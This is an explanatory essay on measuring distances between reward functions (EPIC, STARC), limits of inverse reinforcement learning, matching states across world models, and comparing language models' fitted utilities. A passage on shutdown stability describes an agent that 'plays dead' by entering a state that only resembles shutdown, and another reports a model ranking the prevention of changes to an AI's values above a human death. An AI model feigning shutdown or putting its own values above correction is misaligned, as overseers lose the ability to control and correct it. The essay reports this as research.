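Here the potentials are 3 in the hall, 12 in the kitchen and 0 at the charger. The reward for going from the hall to the kitchen becomes 0 + 0.5 · 12 − 3 = 3. Along any route, each step adds a potential that the next step removes, leaving only the starting potential. Both totals fall by 3, the potential of the hall, so the gap between them stays the same. Designers use shaping to reward a program for progress before it reaches its goal.

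### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores shaping and scale. It puts each function into a standard form, normalises it and measures the remaining difference. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions that we choose. For each move, we add γ times the average reward for leaving the state it reaches, subtract the average reward for leaving the state it starts from, and subtract γ times the overall average.

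To apply this to the robot, we need rewards for all nine moves between its three states, including moves it can't make. Let R₁ give the other moves 0, and let R₂ be the shaped version of R₁ for all nine. If every state is equally likely, the average reward under R₁ for a move from the hall is 1, from the kitchen 5 and from the charger 0, so the overall average is 2. The standard reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 0 + 0.5 · 5 − 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0.5. Under R₂, the averages for the hall and the kitchen are 0.5 and −4.5, and the overall average is −0.5, so the standard reward is 3 − 2.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5. The other eight moves also have the same standard reward under R₁ and R₂.

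EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a *coverage distribution*, which specifies how much each transition counts. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so R₁ is at distance 0 from both R₂ and 10 · R₁. The distance between R₁ and R₃ is 0.20 if all nine moves count equally.

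Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits how much a program can lose by following the best policy for the wrong function. The loss, measured by R₁, is at most

16K · ‖R₁‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards and K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the best policies use. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, so it can cover environments in which nobody has tested the program. It can also be very loose. For R₁ and R₃ it is more than 250, although the robot can't lose more than 4.5.

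### STARC

A distance of 0.20 looks small for two functions that differ on the robot's only real choice. EPIC also counts agreement on moves the robot can't make. If R₁ and R₃ both also gave a reward of 900 for going from the charger to the hall, the distance would fall to about 0.003, even though they would still differ on the route.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes the comparison depend on the environment. It starts from a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one into the other by shaping, positive rescaling and *S′-redistribution*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same theorem. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states but keeps the expected reward of every action the same. It can change the reward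 for an impossible transition by any amount.

A STARC metric has three steps:

1. It uses a linear standard form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution. One choice is c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where the environment determines the next state S′, and V(s) is the expected total reward from s under some fixed policy.
2. It divides the result by its size, using any mathematical norm, unless every entry is zero.
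3. It measures the distance between the two results.

For the robot, we use the fixed policy of going straight to the charger. On R₁, V is 3 in the hall and 15 in the kitchen, so the standard reward for entering the kitchen is 0 − 3 + 0.5 · 15 = 4.5. Every other possible move has a standard reward of 0. The standard reward for entering the kitchen is also 4.5 on R₂, but −1.5 on R₃. Normalising the three rewards gives 1, 1 and −1 in suitable units, so R₂ is at distance 0 from R₁, and R₃ is as far from R₁ as possible.

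The table compares the measures, with the maximum STARC distance set to 1. In the last row, we swapped "hall" and "kitchen" in R₁, so the robot gets 15 for going to the charger from the hall and 3 for going there from the kitchen.

| Compared with R₁ | Raw distance | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 · R₁ | 137.7 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂, the shaped version | 12.7 | 0 | 0 |
| R₃, which favours the direct route | 6 | 0.20 | 1 |
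| R₁ with two names swapped | 17.0 | 0.64 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues also prove a regret bound. There is a constant U for the environment such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is how much worse π₂ is than π₁ on R₁. The proof first shows that if two standardised functions are close, no policy's value can differ much between them. If no policy's value differs by more than ε, and one function ranks policy A at least as high as policy B, then A can be at most 2ε worse than B on the other function. Undoing the normalisation then multiplies this bound by at most a constant times the range of R₁.

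EPIC has no bound of this form, because the rewards can be enormous even when the range of policy values is tiny, as in the example with the 900. STARC metrics also give a lower bound, so if the distance is large, relying on the wrong function loses a lot of value for some pair of policies. Any two metrics with both properties agree up to constant factors, which Skalse and colleagues take to mean that nobody can substantially improve on STARC. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the factors are small, so metrics of this kind may still differ greatly in practice.

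STARC's dependence on the environment is also a drawback. Someone who wants to know whether two reward functions will agree in a building with different doors has to recalculate the STARC distance. An EPIC distance of 0 with full coverage guarantees the same best policies whatever the doors are like. Gleave and colleagues point out that no metric could give a lower bound for every environment, since the choice of reward function makes no difference where actions have no effect.

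### How well the distances predict behaviour

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared learned reward functions with the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies on each function and scored them with the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the new maze.

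| Reward function | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | True score in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
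| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance predicts a good score under any of the distributions. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so only the mixture reveals the problem.

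To compare STARC with EPIC, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured how well 223 different metrics correlated with the loss from following the best policy for the wrong function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Changing STARC's norm from one based on sums of squares to one based on sums of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm had a much larger effect on EPIC's standard form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination based on the largest single value.

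Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC on a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they could only estimate distances from samples. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it when the real distance was 0. They think this is because the estimate adds up absolute values, so random errors don't cancel. The ranking is still useful, but a single estimated distance means little without others to compare it with.

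Later work has concentrated on missing data. EPIC's averages include transitions that may never occur, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this requires evaluating learned functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Its metric, DARD, averages over transitions that are closer to being physically possible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) argues that both metrics still fail when most transitions are missing from the sample. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a program that can only move to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them.

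In the robot example, this goes wrong if we have data only for the four possible moves and average over those. The averages for different rooms then cover different destinations, so the shaping no longer cancels. The EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ becomes 0.31, although they rank every policy alike. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the standard form to reduce such errors. In tests ranging from grids to the video game StarCraft II, they found that their metric was better than earlier ones at recognising reward functions inferred from the same agent. They also object that STARC needs value functions, which can take almost as much computation as the training these metrics are meant to avoid.

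*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot on it and revises it over five rounds. On ten robot-arm tasks, the resulting functions had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But closeness didn't predict how well the trained robots performed, with rank correlations of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four tasks in other simulated environments. With revision, the distance on the robot-arm tasks fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

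This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. The transitions came from competent policies, so their coverage was narrow, like the coverage that missed Mirage. A reward function can also train a robot well because it is easy to learn from. But the result suggests that EPIC is better at separating good reward functions from hopeless ones than at ranking reasonable ones.

### What the metrics assume

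EPIC's correlation step is a variance normalisation, because dividing each standard form by its standard deviation and halving the distance between the results gives the same number as the formula with ρ. The coverage distribution is therefore a measure over outcomes, and it affects the answer, as the measures for moral theories do. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to have a small EPIC distance from its target, so the choice of transitions affects the reward function as well as its evaluation.

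The metrics use these scales only to measure distance, but someone unsure which function is right might also use them to add the functions together. The standard deviations of R₁ and R₃ in EPIC's standard form are 3.81 and 4.08, which gives an exchange rate of 0.93. The STARC calculation gives a rate of 4.5 / 1.5 = 3. With equal credence in the two functions, the kitchen route is clearly better at a rate of 0.93, and the two routes tie at a rate of 3. Neither rate measures how much is at stake on each function, because both metrics treat R₁ and 10 · R₁ as the same.

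Engineers do add rewards normalised in this way. *PoEM* (2026) rescales 20 reward functions for text using the mean and standard deviation of each over 36,000 responses, then mixes them. A different set of responses could change the relative weight of two rewards in the mixture. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) finds that the reward models people use to train language models differ greatly in the scale and range of their scores. It compares how they rank the same answers to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ranking avoids the problem of scale but ignores how much better one answer is than another.

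The metrics also depend on which rewards belong to which room. If we swap the words "hall" and "kitchen" in both reward functions, the environment and the coverage distribution, every distance stays the same. If we swap them in R₁ alone, the new function is 0.64 from the original by EPIC and 1 by STARC. The two functions contain the same nine numbers, so Armstrong's relabelling argument would apply to them and set the exchange rate at 1. The metrics distinguish them because the robot has to act in the actual hall and kitchen.

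### What behaviour reveals about rewards

All of these comparisons need two reward functions to start with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics for datasets that contain the true rewards, but the true rewards are often what designers are trying to learn. Inverse reinforcement learning infers them from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and this can be true even with unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The reward function is then *partially identifiable*.

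How much we can learn from an agent's behavior depends on how it chooses actions. If it always takes the best action, we can learn which actions are best in each state, but we can't learn how it ranks all policies except in trivial environments. If it also breaks ties without showing us every best action, we can't even work out its full set of best policies.

We can learn more about an agent's reward function when its behaviour is noisier. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · value), where β measures its sensitivity to value. Skalse and Abate prove that if we know β, the environment and the discount factor, such an agent's policy determines its reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution. We can then recover the agent's full ranking of policies and the scale of its rewards. For example, if β is 0.2, a robot with reward function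 R₁ takes the kitchen route 71% of the time, from which we can infer that the route is better by 4.5.

However, we can infer the scale only if we know β. If we double every reward and halve β, the robot still takes the kitchen route 71% of the time. To compare the scales of two agents, we must assume something about their relative sensitivity, just as we had to assume something about Raphael's credence to infer his exchange rate. Learning the rule of choice from the same data doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner that favours simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available, in which both the rewards and the rule are wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) concludes that inverse reinforcement learning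 alone can be insufficient to characterise the preferences of agents who don't discount at a constant rate, as people often don't.

Reward functions that are equivalent in the setting where we learned them can also disagree in another. At a discount factor of 0.5, R₁ and R₂ rank all the robot's policies alike. At 0.1, they rank the direct route and the kitchen route in opposite order: R₁ gives them 3 and 1.5, while R₂ gives them 0 and 3.3. The STARC distance between the two functions rises from 0 to 1.

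A much smaller change can have the same effect, because potentials of any size fit the same behaviour. If we shape R₁ with a potential of −500 in the kitchen, the new function is equivalent to R₁ at a discount factor of 0.5 but favours the opposite route at 0.49. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the transition probabilities change at all, or if the discount factor changes in an environment where actions affect what happens next, functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at the maximum distance from each other.

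These are worst cases, and a learner biased toward simple functions may never choose a potential of −500. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* proposes measuring how much performance an application could lose if the learner picks the wrong function from those that fit the data. If the robot's discount factor is 0.1 and R₁ is correct, the robot loses half its reward by following R₂, because it gets 1.5 through the kitchen instead of 3 on the direct route.

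## Matching outcomes across different models of the world

EPIC and STARC can compare two reward functions because both functions score the same moves between the same rooms. Two agents that divide the world differently don't share a set of moves to score, and the same problem arises when one agent changes its theory of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If they replace its classical physics with quantum physics, the new model may not contain atoms, and the goal is then undefined for all the new states. This is an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model.

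The machine would avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we want the machine to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy that it might learn to manipulate.

### Maps between two models

The method in the paper applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces a sensor reading, all with known probabilities. Let Tˣ be the table of transition probabilities for action x, and A the table of probabilities for the readings. The old model (0) and the new one (1) use the same actions and readings, because the agent still has the same body. We then match the states as follows:

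1. We choose a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states.
2. We choose a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.
3. We predict the effect of each action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the old transition probabilities and translating the result back. We also use the new model to predict the old one, and each model to predict the other's sensor readings.
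4. We keep the pair of maps with the smallest total error.
5. We give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

The total error is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty for predicting with the wrong probabilities, added up over all starting states. If a result is certain and the prediction gave it a probability of q, the penalty is −ln q. (The paper's displayed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ, but those tables don't have compatible sizes, and the text describes the version used here.)

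In the paper's example, a robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a value of 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program that started from random maps and improved them in small steps found several local optima. The best result of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, new square 2 with old square 2, and new square 4 with old square 3. It split the new centre square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1, and every other square has a value of 0.

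If the robot moves right from the new centre square, it will certainly reach square 4. In the old model, this corresponds to starting on square 2 or 3 and moving to square 3 or 4. Translating that result back gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.36, so the penalty is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. If the robot tries to move right from the right end, the same procedure correctly predicts that it will stay there, with no penalty. If it moves left from the right end, it reaches square 4, but the prediction gives that result a probability of only 0.715. The longer corridor has no perfect match in the shorter one, but the map still pairs their right ends, so the robot keeps its goal.

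This method produces both a pairing and a scale, because each new value is an average of old values. The two models therefore share a unit, and no new state can be rated higher than the best old one. If the new physics made something far more valuable possible, the robot could not represent that. The method also assumes that a state's value depends on how the state behaves. If the designers valued the right end because visitors come in there, and the door turns out to be on square 4, the method would still send the robot to square 5.

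### The mirror image

The match in the paper's example is easy to find because the sensor distinguishes the ends and "left" means the same in both models. If a map swapped the ends, it would give the true reading at each end a probability of 0, and the penalty would be infinite.

Suppose instead that the sensor shows only whether the robot is at an end. The robot can either stay where it is or move to a random neighbouring square. One end of the corridor is bad and the other is good, so the old squares have values of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table uses the map from the original example, with the centre square split evenly, and the same map with the old corridor reversed.

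| New square | Value, true match | Value, mirror image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Both matches have exactly the same error. Let σ be the reflection that swaps the old corridor's ends and its two middle squares. The corridor behaves the same in both directions, so σT₀σ = T₀ for each action and A₀σ = A₀. If we replace φ with σφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹σ, the prediction for the new model becomes

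φ⁻¹σT₀σφ = φ⁻¹T₀φ

which is what it was before. The predictions for the old model are reflected, but so are the facts they have to fit, and the total stays the same. This is true of every map, so whichever one fits best, its mirror image fits equally well.

A robot on square 1 should wander if the true match is right and stay if the mirror image is right. If it gives the two matches equal credence, every square has a value of 0 and it has no reason to prefer one action over another. A better search wouldn't help. The paper requires the method to ignore the states' labels, so it can't use the squares' names to choose between the matches.

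Any difference between the ends breaks the tie, but a small difference breaks it only slightly. Suppose a light at the left end is red 51% of the time and blue otherwise, and a light at the right end is blue 51% of the time and red otherwise. The mirror image is then worse by about 0.003 in total, compared with a penalty of 1.02 for the single prediction above. The robot would need about 5,000 readings at each end before the difference in frequencies exceeded two standard errors.

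The tie is harmless if the values have the same symmetry as the corridor. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) defines a symmetry as a rearrangement of states and actions that preserves both the transition probabilities and the rewards. In its example, an agent on a ring of three squares should keep returning to square 2. Swapping squares 1 and 3, along with the actions left and right, is a symmetry because the goal stays at square 2.

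If the goal were on square 1, the swap would move it to square 3. If we ignore the rewards, we can also rotate the ring without swapping left and right. Keeping the actions fixed rules out the mirror image in a corridor, but in a ring the goal can still end up on any of the three squares.

### Learning from a different body

If two agents have different bodies, they may not share actions or sensor readings either, and de Blanc leaves that case open. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) address it with a learner that watches one demonstration by an agent with a different body and tries to reproduce its pattern of behaviour. The learner compares the distances between the demonstrator's states and actions with the distances between its own, without directly comparing its individual states with the demonstrator's.

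The measure is the *Gromov-Wasserstein distance*. Let u(x, y) be the share of weight that a match puts on pairing the demonstrator's point x with the learner's point y. The squared distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|² · u(x, y) · u(x′, y′)

over all matches u that use up each point's weight, where the sum covers every two pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′). For example, suppose the demonstrator visits the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, with equal weight on each.

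| Points the learner visits | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| 10, 11, 13 | 0 |
| 0, −1, −3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.44 |
| 0, 2, 6 | 3.11 |

Shifting or reflecting the path does not change the measure, and neither does changing the order in which the learner visits the points. Doubling the path's size changes the measure a lot, so someone has to choose units of length for the two bodies before matching them.

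Fickinger and colleagues prove a theorem about worlds that have the same rewards, transition probabilities and starting conditions under some distance-preserving map. If the demonstration is optimal, the policy that minimises the distance is a distance-preserving copy of an optimal policy. The minimising policy may not be optimal itself, because a map can preserve distances without preserving rewards.

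In a reflected maze tested by Fickinger and colleagues, every distance-preserving copy of the best route was also a best route, and the learner found one. A cart with a pole, whose state and action are described by five numbers, learned to swing the pole up by imitating a pendulum described by only three. But when a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to walk forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. Fickinger and colleagues suggest trying several seeds to find the optimal policy, but recognising that policy requires knowing that the goal was to go forwards.

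A little outside information is enough to choose the direction. In another experiment, the learner also received a reward for reaching the end of a maze, and it did about as well as a learner that had watched a demonstrator with the same body as its own. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that starts from a few known pairs of corresponding points. In the corridor, one pair would be enough, such as new square 5 and the old right end. A pair at the exact centre of a symmetric world wouldn't help, because the reflection leaves that point in place.

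### Distances that include rewards

We could rule out the mirror image by comparing rewards as well as movements. A *bisimulation metric* does this for any two states, even in different environments. In a common version, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(s, a, t, a) ]

where W is the average distance between the next states when we pair them as favourably as possible. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards and leads to states that are close in turn.

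Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use such a metric to ask whether an agent that lets people shut it down will still do so in a slightly different environment. They don't need to know how many states the new environment has or which old states they correspond to. Suppose every policy within ε of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best one reaches shutdown in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead".

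An agent plays dead by entering a state that resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Such a state can be as close to real shutdown as we like on the metric, yet only real shutdown is safe. So a very small distance doesn't guarantee that two states match in the respect we care about.

The metric also depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas EPIC and STARC remove that dependence. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and a state gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. A copy of that state with its rewards written in units a tenth of the size gives 10 at every step, so its distance from the original is 9 / (1 − 0.5) = 18. A state that never gives any reward is closer to the original, at a distance of 2. To use the metric for matching, we therefore need rewards in both worlds and an exchange rate between them. A robot in an ontological crisis has no rewards in its new model, and there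 is no exchange rate between the rewards of two agents with separate goals.

### Translating features and statements

Recent work on translation between models usually assumes that the models have something in common. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a person and a machine consider the same possible courses of events but describe them by different features. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function that exactly converts one party's features into the other's for every course of events.

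Suppose a person counts the parcels that a robot delivers, while the robot counts large and small parcels separately. We can translate the robot's features into the person's by adding the two counts. If the person values each parcel at 3, the robot should give both its features a weight of 3. If the person counted the two sizes separately and the robot counted only the total, no translation would exist. When a translation does exist, mirror images cause no problem because, unlike in the corridor example, both parties already agree which course of events is which.

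*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) translates statements, rather than features, between agents who are aware of different possibilities. Negation is one difficulty. If one traveller knows about trains, buses and ferries, and another knows only about trains and buses, "not by train" includes ferries only for the first. The paper's conditions for a consistent translation therefore preserve negation only as far as the agents' differing awareness allows. A translation of values would face the same limit, since the second traveller has no statement about ferries to attach a value to.

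### The same sentences for different language models

Language models seem to offer an easier match, because two of them can read the same sentence whatever their internal states are like. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, in both orders, because some models always pick the same letter when they are indifferent. They then fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

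P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utilities of more capable models were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learned from overlapping data.

These utilities have no common unit. If we double every mean and standard deviation for one model, its choice probabilities stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues compare models by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of a model's utilities. The comparison can therefore show that two models value the outcomes in similar proportions, but not how much is at stake for each model.

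The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose one model gives three outcomes values of −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them 1, 0 and −1. Their similarity is −1, the lowest possible. If we add a disaster with a value of −10 in both models and a medical breakthrough with a value of 10 in both, the similarity rises to 0.98, although the models still rank the original three in opposite orders. The 500 outcomes include both an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth and a gift of $10, so we should expect some agreement.

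In the best-known result, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues call this an exchange rate, but it compares two goods within one model rather than the scales of two models. To calculate such figures, they fit the curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country. If a is the same for both countries, the trade-off is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b.

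A gap of 0.46 gives a ratio of ten to one if a is 0.2, but only 1.6 to one if a is 1. If the two variances add to 1, a model with this gap would choose the Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives 68% of the time. A large ratio can therefore come from a mild preference in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

### Whether the sentences mean the same

Matching by wording assumes that a sentence describes the same outcome for every model. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that all agents understand the labels for values in much the same way. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put the questions after unrelated programming text. But these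 tests only compare a model with itself, and two models could each be consistent while interpreting the same sentence differently.

Some of the sentences clearly do differ between models. "You receive $10" is about whichever model is reading it, so using it for two models matches outcomes by position, as "I get the job" did for Ann and Bob. One of the paper's sample questions, about saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion, matches outcomes by state, because it describes the same event to GPT-4o, which is an OpenAI model, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which belongs to a competitor. The list therefore mixes two kinds of match that gave different answers about who should get the job.

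The question can also be read in different ways because it asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. For example, news that rescuers saved ten people from an avalanche in Egypt also implies very unusual weather, while the same news from Switzerland does not. A model could therefore prefer the Swiss news without valuing Swiss lives more. The problem is smaller for illnesses that are common everywhere, but the model's preference can still depend on what else it infers from each sentence.

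*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task a model is doing changes how it ranks outcomes, using 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model faced the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the outcomes about human lives alone, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.42 for one model's least similar pair of tasks. Disasters and fortunes keep the overall correlation high, as in the example with five outcomes.

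They also measured trade-offs as ratios of utilities, with "no change" set to 0 for every task. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For human lives and money, the largest ratio was 1.89 times the smallest. In the school essay task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script task and for none in the other three tasks.

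These shifts are much smaller than the tenfold gap between American and Japanese lives, and Trhlik and colleagues calculate their ratios differently, so their results don't refute that figure. But they do show that a sentence doesn't fully describe the outcome a model is evaluating. We could treat each combination of sentence and task as a separate outcome, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home. The list of 50 would then grow to 250, and we could compare two models only within the same task.

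Consistent answers also may not carry over to behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit, but the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks in simulated software environments. A model could show strikingly different values in the two formats, so two models that give identical answers to a questionnaire may still act on different priorities.
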